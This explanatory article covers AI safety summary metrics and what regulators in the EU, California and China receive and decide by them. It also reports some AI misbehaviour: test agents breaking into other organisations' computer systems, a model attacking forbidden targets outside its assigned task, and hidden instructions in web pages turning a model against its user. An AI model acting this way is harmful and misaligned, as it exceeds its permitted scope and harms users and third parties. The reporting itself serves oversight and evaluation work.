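# Summary safety metrics reported to AI regulators and what they omit about model internals

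## The basics of safety scores and model internals

Developers of advanced AI models often report safety using summary metrics, which are single figures or grades that stand for many test results. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of the rule-breaking requests in one group of tests, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Developers send these metrics to regulators, in some places because the law requires it, and publish them in system cards, the public documents that report a model's evaluations and safeguards at release.

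To get "99%", testers might write 1,000 requests that they consider harmful and send each one to Model A. A grader, either a person or another AI model, then applies a rule to decide whether each reply is a refusal. The testers count 990 refusals and divide by 1,000. The figure is therefore an average over the model's outputs, and it depends on the choice of requests and grading rule.

An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, that someone runs on a model to learn what it can do or tends to do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study based partly on interviews with 16 experts, reports that evaluators currently give a model a variety of inputs and check its outputs against ethical and safety goals, which the evaluator or the developer has typically set.

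The meaning of a safety score depends on the grader's rule, and these rules differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's own safety policies. A model could pass without refusing, for instance by answering a dangerous question with general safety advice.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

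Capability is what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, while propensity is what it tends to do when left to act. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of capability: a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Using this definition doesn't require settling whether a machine really tries. A poor result counts against a capability only when it comes from a lack of ability rather than something else.

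An AI system's performance on a task often depends on its propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than one would predict from its skills alone.

Capability and propensity also need different scales. More capability never hurts on a task, so a capability test can use increasingly difficult tasks. But too little or too much of a propensity can make the result worse. The same paper illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both end up with less on average than a moderately cautious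 system, which takes the 50% chance of $30.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism. Each test item has a lower bound *b*ₗ and an upper bound *b*ᵤ on a scale from −3 to +3. A system with propensity *θ* should succeed on the item if *b*ₗ ≤ *θ* ≤ *b*ᵤ and fail otherwise, provided that nothing else affects the result.

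Model A's 99% measures propensity. It doesn't show whether Model A could write correct instructions for a nerve agent if it didn't refuse. To find out, testers have to remove or bypass the refusals and supply whatever else brings out the model's full ability, such as good prompts, tools, computing time and further training on the task. This is called elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' safety policies, seven of which include elicitation. Some developers also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has had little or no safety training, for the same purpose.

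### The common kinds of summary metric

Six kinds turn up again and again in safety reports.

- Refusal rate: the share of harmful requests that the model declines.
- Attack success rate: the share of deliberate attempts to get around the model's protections that produce the forbidden output.
- Benchmark accuracy: the share of a fixed, standard set of tasks that the model gets right.
- Uplift over a human control group: how much better people do at a task with the model than similar people do without it, for example with only the internet.
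- Task time horizon: the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes at a stated rate of success, often 50%.
- Risk tier: a defined level of capability or risk at which a developer's own rules demand stronger safeguards.

A refusal rate means little on its own, because a model that refused every request would score 100%, so developers usually also report a figure for harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) instead combines five evaluations into one index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

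Attack success rates depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that adversaries design to get past a model's refusals), OpenAI counts the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. A model that stops 99% of individual attempts can therefore still fail against most attackers who try a hundred times.

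Time horizons, the least familiar of the six, measure the tasks an AI agent can reliably complete by how long they would take a person. The agent itself may take more or less time. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), agents in 2025 could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

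People at the developer assign a risk tier by looking at many results and deciding which description fits, whereas the other five metrics are calculated by division. OpenAI's rules, for example, have a "High" level for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level for capabilities that could open up a new kind of threat, which calls for safeguards even during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A single tier can summarize many tests. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of biological evaluations for High and for Critical, and a further group of tests that are only informational.

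Anthropic's tiers for chemical and biological weapons work similarly. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgment the company holds "with some uncertainty".

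### The model and the system around it

Members of the public rarely use an AI model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, which is a program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters.

Many safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful output, are in components outside the model. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen for abuse while the system runs, and later detection work that can lead to action against a user. Someone who obtained only the model would get the trained refusals but not the other layers.

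The two Claude names above, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, refer to the same model, with identical weights, deployed as two different systems. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxed some of those safeguards for the vetted users of Mythos 5.1. A request that is blocked on Fable 5.1 may therefore go through on Mythos 5.1. Written instructions can also change the results. When Anthropic tested the model on its public website, the safety instructions that the site places before each conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

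A safety score therefore needs a label showing whether the model was tested with or without safeguards, since a figure such as "Model A refuses 99%" could come from either kind of test. One document can contain both kinds. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests to GPT-6 Astra without the system-level safeguards, to see the model's underlying behaviour, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place.

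### What is inside the model

A model's internals are its weights, its activations, and the computation it performs with them. The weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes at its intermediate layers while processing an input, so they vary with the input.

Current models are neural networks, which consist of many small processing units arranged in layers. Connections run from each layer to the next, and each connection has a weight, which is its strength. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. For example, if 0.5 and 2 arrive over connections with weights of 1 and 0.3, the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero,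 so this unit's activation, the number it passes to the next layer, is 1.1. No single step is harder than this, but a large model has billions of weights.

Software splits the text given to a language model into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Each of the model's layers in turn transforms these lists. In a transformer, the design used in most of today's leading models, an attention mechanism also lets the lists for different tokens affect one another, so the numbers for "bank" can differ depending on whether it appears near "river" or "loan". At the end, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the following token. This process produces both refusals and harmful answers, such as a recipe for a poison. Because the software often picks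 tokens partly at random, the model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next.

Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It improves their results on hard problems and can give a reader some indication of how the model reached its answer. The chain of thought is an output, although OpenAI calls it "internal", because the model produces it token by token, just as it produces the reply. It is distinct from the weights and activations that produced it, which are not text.

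Developers set a model's weights through training rather than writing them by hand. They choose the design, the data and the training objective, then run a procedure that adjusts the weights whenever the model's output misses the target, over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues call this first stage pre-training. In later training, the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, and much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from this stage. For example, the developer rewards refusals of requests about nerve agents rather than typing in an instruction to refuse them, and the procedure finds some setting of the weights that produces those refusals.

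In ordinary software, such as a bank's program that blocks transfers above a limit, an inspector can find the line of source code that sets the limit and see why a given transfer failed. Model A has no such line. Its developer can read every weight and record every activation on any request, but these numbers have no labels, and Model A separates harmful requests from harmless ones through the joint effect of a great many of them. Researchers can recover parts of this process with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers that they train on a model's activations to detect whether some piece of information is present.

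### A record, a forecast and a mechanism

Someone who reads that Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests may want to know how it did in past tests. For example, testers sent 1,000 harmful requests to one version of Model A on a given date, and a grader marked 990 of the replies as refusals. Anyone with the transcripts and the grading rule can check that result, and it stays true whatever Model A does afterwards.

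More often the reader wants a forecast of behaviour in use. Next year millions of people may send Model A requests that no tester thought of, and a few attackers will keep trying for days. The test may also have left out the safeguards in the product they use. Developers do not always offer their figures as forecasts. OpenAI built one set of test conversations around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Ordinary users would presumably see fewer failures than that score suggests, while a determined attacker might see more.

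Or the reader may want to know what mechanism in Model A's computation leads to a refusal. It might respond to the harm an answer would do, or to the presence of alarming words. Either explanation is a claim about internals, and the 1,000 replies are only indirect evidence for it.

It takes an inference to get from a record of past tests to a forecast of what a model will do, or to a description of the mechanism by which it does it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators make that inference explicit by defining the capability they mean and then identifying the uncertainties between it and the score. The same recommendation makes sense for refusals and risk tiers. A regulator who receives a summary metric has at best a record of past tests, but has to decide about a model that people are going to use. The question is how far that record can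 support a forecast or a description of the mechanism.

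## What regulators receive and what they decide by it

How much evidence a safety score must provide depends on the decision based on it. In China, a generative AI service fails a national standard if more than 10% of its sampled answers contain content that the standard lists as a risk. The European Union (EU) has no such pass mark. The developer of an advanced model writes a long report, concludes for itself that the risks are acceptable, and sends the report to officials, who can request more information. In California, developers send some of what they report confidentially to the state's emergency office.

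### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest safety duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials have to identify these models before anyone has tested them, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

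A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

A developer can calculate this figure before training finishes, and it doesn't depend on the choice of test questions or grading rule. It is only a rough indicator of danger, though. Models trained with more computation tend to perform better, but a better training method produces a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a developer can improve performance after training by letting the model compute for longer on each answer. A model slightly under the threshold may therefore be more capable than an older one well over it.

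The threshold therefore mainly determines who has to report. A developer above it may still argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Developers send notifications and related documents to the European Commission, the EU's executive, through a secure platform called EU SEND.

### What a Model Report contains

Developers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what signatories promise on safety and security, including that they will send a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

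In part of this report, the developer outlines the model's architecture, training, capabilities and propensities, lists the versions it will release, and explains how it intends the model to behave. This explanation includes the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts.

The core of the report is the developer's detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding and explain how it decided to go ahead. Evaluations support the justification. Samwald and colleagues ask for all results that bear on the risks, together with how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's capabilities and, where possible, how people did on the same tasks. Each relevant evaluation comes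 with a few randomly chosen transcripts. The developer also compares the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, a distinction missing from a bare statement such as "Model A refuses 99%".

The developer must also include any available reports from independent outside evaluators or, if none tested the model, explain why. Small companies may give less detail.

A Model Report therefore gives officials much more than a score, but little of it concerns the model's internals. The developer must provide only a high-level description of the architecture, and the list of contents has no separate item for findings from the weights or activations. The Code does provide for evaluation teams to work with activations where appropriate, and their results would presumably fall under the general duty to report relevant evaluations. Developers should also tell the AI Office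 about changes that affect the wider risk picture, and one example in the Code is a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read.

### How the developer rates its own risk

For each systemic risk, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Code does not prescribe a format for these estimates. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of phrases such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or numerical ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros.

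These formats carry very different amounts of information. If a developer calls a €10 billion disaster "unlikely", a reader given only that word can't tell whether it means one chance in five, which makes the expected damage €2 billion, or one in 10,000, which makes it €1 million. However, a precise percentage for an event that has never happened may be little more than a guess, and a word avoids suggesting false precision. The supporting results in the rest of the Model Report matter most when the estimate is this coarse.

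To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer normally uses risk tiers, which it defines itself. Under the Code the tiers must be measurable, must rest on capabilities (the developer may add propensities or other measures) and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For four kinds of risk, tiers are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
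- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The word "measurable" leaves plenty of room for judgement. For its CB-1 tier, for example, Anthropic has to decide which test results amount to meaningful help with a known weapon. Two developers with the same results could set different thresholds, and the Code doesn't provide a common one.

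The developer must also leave a safety margin between its estimate and the point where the risk would be unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues say the margin should allow for factors such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, later improvements in capability, and attackers who get around the safeguards. They don't say how large the margin should be, only that it should be appropriate.

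Signatories agree to release a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. If they haven't, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw it, improve the safeguards, and assess it again. This is a real constraint, but developers apply it to themselves, and the AI Office doesn't approve the model before release. The office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security laws require them.

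If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report immediately. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any new information about the wider risk picture, but not the evaluation results. For about three weeks, officials may therefore have the developer's justification for releasing a model that people are already using, but not the test results that support it.

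Regulators should at least know the developer's rules by then. A separate document, the developer's Framework, sets out the tiers and how the developer uses them. The developer must finalise it at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days of finalising it. Officials can then check whether the developer moved a tier boundary after seeing the scores.

The developer must also update a Model Report when something seriously undermines the case for release, such as a serious incident, further training that changes the model's capabilities, or new reasons to doubt that the evaluations carry over to real use. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months unless the model's capabilities, propensities and surroundings are unchanged, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model qualifies for the exemption described below.

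The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. A reader who sees "moderate risk" in the public version can't tell whether the AI Office received the same label or a full set of probabilities.

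### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Most scores in a Model Report only inform the developer's overall judgement, but one comparison of scores has a direct effect. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, the developer can drop some of the Code's duties. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for this.

- After working through how the risk could arise, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model than for the reference model.
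- On relevant, state-of-the-art but "light-weight" benchmarks, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, for instance in architecture, capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

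When the developer compares the scores, it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

The reference model has to qualify too. Either it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. The developer also needs enough visibility into the model's characteristics, which the Code assumes for any model the developer built itself. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable. If the model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the duties it skipped.

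A developer that meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model for the risk in question. It also doesn't have to give such evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates stop as well. The developer still has to submit the Model Report and show in it how it met the conditions.

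Suppose the reference model scores 40% on a biology benchmark and 55% on a hacking benchmark, while the new model scores 38% and 60%. If all other conditions are met, the developer can skip outside testing for biological risk but not for cyberattacks. Because the new model fails the comparison on one risk, the six-monthly updates also continue if it is among the developer's most capable models.

A rule like this saves developers from repeating expensive outside testing for every modest variant of a model that has already been through it, and leaves skilled evaluators more time for the most capable new models. Officials can also check the benchmark condition easily.

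The condition about differences is broader, but it depends on what the developer knows. A benchmark of biology questions measures capability, so a new model could match the reference model's score while being more inclined to deceive its users. A developer that never looked for such a change in propensity has no known difference to report, and skipping outside evaluation removes one way somebody might have found it. The requirement of no "other reasonable grounds" for concern helps only if somebody has looked for them. Models from before July 2025 are another weakness, since they can serve as the reference without having been through the Code's own assessment.

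### The AI Office's first requests for information

The European Commission doesn't have to accept a Model Report as submitted. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to a model to run its own evaluations, and order developers to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the AI Office has held with developers since 2025, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough.

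The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI models. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that requests had gone to more than 30 companies. The error may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published on the weekend of 29 August. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the post.

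The August requests were binding, although Mätzler gives their title as "Simple request for information" and the Commission's spokesman calls them simple requests in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mondaq explains that companies can decline to answer the simple requests the AI Office can send about certain AI systems, but that general-purpose models come under a different provision. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, along with several Chinese companies.

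Some of the requests were about safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The rest sought information from companies about copyright and training data. The safety questions followed a summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

Model Reports should already cover outside evaluations. Presumably the AI Office wanted more detail than it had, or some of the companies hadn't signed the Code. Such requests come before any formal investigation, so they aren't findings against anyone.

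The AI Office's size partly determines how closely it can examine the answers. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists a panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser for model testing, whom the staff can also call on. Even so, a few dozen people have to deal with every Model Report, Framework, incident report and reply. A one-word risk estimate probably appeals to them because it is quick to read.

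### California, New York and Illinois

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies more on publication. A large developer has to write, follow and publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it also publishes a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. Anyone can read these documents, so journalists, researchers and competitors do some of the checking that officials do in Brussels.

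Regulators also receive some information confidentially. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and sometimes they never release it. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't request them.

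The Office receives a summary of an assessment that the developer designed and carried out on its own model. The digest describes no power for the Office to approve the model or to stop the developer from using it. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a developer breaks the law, for example by failing to publish its framework. Submitting a worrying summary on time would not in itself break the law. The summaries are mainly useful as warnings, so the Office needs staff who can recognise when a summary is worrying.

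An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to judge whether they had followed their own safety rules. Even then, the state would have received only a high-level summary, sent to the Attorney General by the auditor rather than the developer. The law as passed does not include this requirement.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on developers publishing their safety rules and reporting serious incidents to the state. Illinois SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it claims and followed its own rules. It is harder to determine whether those tests measure the right thing, and a compliance audit may not cover that.

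### China's pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025. The standard, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 types of risk in the output of generative AI services. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

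To prepare for the tests, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 types. It also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history, religion and ethnic groups. The provider updates all three banks at least once a month. Testers draw random samples from the banks and also sample the model's training data.

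| What testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 types of risk |
| Answers, judged by keywords or classification software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 types of risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
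| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items for each kind of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by keywords or classification software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

In samples of the smallest permitted size, a model may give up to 100 bad answers out of 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. If the model misses any threshold for its output, that part of the assessment is "non-compliant". As with every score of this kind, the sample size limits how much the results can establish.

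The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider can't reach it by adding a filter that blocks bad answers. In that respect, the standard is clearer than many system cards.

A model can score well on these averages while failing every question on one subject. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism, the minimum the standard suggests for that type. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that failed all of these and passed the rest would score about 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions in its bank concern terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 when it should have refused, and refused the rest, would still have a refusal rate of 96%. The scores also give a dangerous answer no more weight than a merely offensive one.

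The standard contains little about model internals. Providers are supposed to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on particular inputs. But the assessor checks this by reviewing the provider's technical plans and inspection records rather than the model itself.

The consequences of passing or failing are less clear. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. The 90% mark is among its main requirements, but the detailed test methods and the refusal marks are in an appendix "for reference". However, providers of public AI services that could sway opinion have to file with the Chinese authorities, and according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration and testing. A provider that missed the marks could therefore expect trouble with its filing, even though the standard itself doesn't ban the service. In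 a note to the English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

### Government testers that can't forbid a release

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced models, but neither is a regulator. They work largely through agreements with developers. They get access to a model and produce their own results, so they rely less on the developer's summary than an official who reads a Model Report does.

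Neither body can stop a release. If one of them finds a serious weakness, the developer decides what to do about it, perhaps under pressure from the government or the press. So a system card's mention of testing by one of these institutes is evidence of outside scrutiny, not a licence to release the model. Readers should also look for what the testers found, because a developer can mention a test without publishing its result.

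### Pass marks compared with disclosure

The same figure has different consequences under these regimes. Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests. In China, it would pass the 95% threshold if it did as well on the provider's own questions, and the assessor would then check whether it also refuses too many harmless ones. In the EU, 99% has no fixed consequence. The developer would have to explain how the figure supports its case that a risk is acceptable, and officials could ask about the remaining 1%. In California, the public might read the figure in a transparency report, but the state would have nothing to decide unless the developer had broken a duty to publish or report.

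A pass mark appeals to regulators because every provider must meet the same threshold, two officials will reach the same decision from the same result, and a company can't change the threshold after a bad test. But in China, each provider writes its own questions, so equal marks don't guarantee equally hard tests. A provider also has little reason to improve a model that already scores 91%.

Disclosure suits a field in which tests go out of date quickly, because developers can adopt a better test without waiting for a new standard, but it gives the reader much more work. Under the Code, developers still need measurable tiers, which act as a kind of pass mark, but each developer sets its own. An official therefore has to judge whether the threshold is sensible as well as whether the model falls below it, and may be reading several reports that all use different thresholds.

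Part of the difference comes from the kind of risk. China's 31 types are mostly things a chatbot could get wrong every day, such as a discriminatory remark or a false claim about someone. Each does limited harm, so tolerating a certain rate of them makes some sense. The EU's four compulsory risks are rare but could do enormous harm. Withholding working instructions for a nerve agent 90% of the time would be useless, since an attacker could ask again, and even 99.9% might not be enough if thousands of people were trying. No one has yet found a percentage for such risks that a regulator could safely write into law.

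## How a score is made and how uncertain it is

OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra two scores, 63.33% and 90.00%, on a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. It calculated both scores from the same answers and changed only how it treated refusals. The company's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, so only the second score exceeds it.

Testers make choices like this throughout the process of turning transcripts, which are the full records of what a model received, wrote and did, into the headline figure. Most of these choices are defensible, but each one discards information and can change the result. Chance adds further error, which testers can estimate with statistics.

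### The prompts and the version of the model

Testers first decide what to ask. In OpenAI's test of refusals in biology, 99.8% of Astra's replies to the most severe requests were safe. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused only 82.9% of the requests on SecureBio's list of things a model should refuse. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two organisations wrote their lists separately and define a good reply differently. Still, one might have expected SecureBio's figure to be the higher one, since it tested Astra with safeguards around it, while OpenAI tested the model alone.

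The choice of prompts can also favour one model over another. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from attacker models that it had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this selection accounts for part of Astra's lead over those models. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data.

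A model's name doesn't fully identify what the testers ran. Developers update models under the same name, and OpenAI compares Astra with the latest versions of its older models, whose scores may differ from those at launch. Scores also depend on the settings used. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier targets outside the assigned task. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden targets in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra puts Sol's rate at 48%, perhaps because that figure covers other effort settings.

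Testers also make mistakes. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on health tests because it had misconfigured the tests. An official using the original card would have the wrong scores.

### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results both before and after they apply safeguards. It illustrates this with four models that are now old, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Those two correctly answered 70–75% of a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with fewer than 15%.

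Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. A report that gave only the compliance rates would make o1 and Gemini look equally safe. If someone stole the weights of both models and removed the refusals, o1 would be more useful to a chemical weapons maker. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they could only approximate the models' capabilities by asking questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

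Astra's cybersecurity results show a larger gap. Under ordinary safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows that a security flaw is usable. Under the looser settings that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Sol's figures were 5% and 90%. Someone who saw only the results under ordinary safeguards might conclude that both models were poor at writing exploits and that Astra was the worse of the two.

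### Elicitation and the number of attempts

A capability score also depends on how hard the testers tried. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where the test set-up held a model back. Supplying missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%, and hacking agents kept improving as testers let them process orders of magnitude more text. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound.

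Removing a model's refusals, which produces a "helpful-only" version, doesn't always raise its score. In a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the standard Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. In a test about coronaviruses entering cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. Evaluators therefore have reason to test both versions and use the higher result, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

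The number of attempts can change a score just as much. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long hacking challenges. Astra solved nine of them (90%) at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The 90% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 59% figure to one who has a single chance.

Retries also help attackers. Gray Swan, which tests the robustness of AI systems, estimated how often hidden instructions in a web page or file could make Astra act against its user. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The figures for a single attempt would be lower.

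The rise from a 1% failure rate on one attempt to 63% over 100 holds only if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of failure. If Model A instead always gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and never to the other 99%, repeating a prompt doesn't change the result. Testers who collect one reply per prompt would report a 1% failure rate in both cases. To tell them apart, they need to send each prompt many times and keep the results for each prompt separate.

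### The grader

A grader reduces each reply, which may be many pages long, to a score. ExploitBench, one of the hacking benchmarks in Astra's system card, awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the card, gives credit only for a working attack. A model that always got most of the way but never finished an attack would score well on ExploitBench and zero on ExploitGym.

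The scoring rule can also reward the wrong thing, such as length. In OpenAI's health tests, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to satisfy the grader's criteria. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

Graders make mistakes as well. If *p* is the true failure rate, *s* is the share of real failures the grader catches, and *f* is the share of good replies it wrongly marks as failures, the reported failure rate will on average be

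*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose Model A fails on 10 of 1,000 requests. A grader with *s* = 90% and *f* = 1% catches nine of the failures and wrongly flags about ten of the 990 good replies. The testers then report a failure rate of 1.9%, almost twice the true rate of 1%. If the same grader never flagged good replies, they would report 0.9%. A larger test wouldn't remove either error, because the grader would still make mistakes at the same rates.

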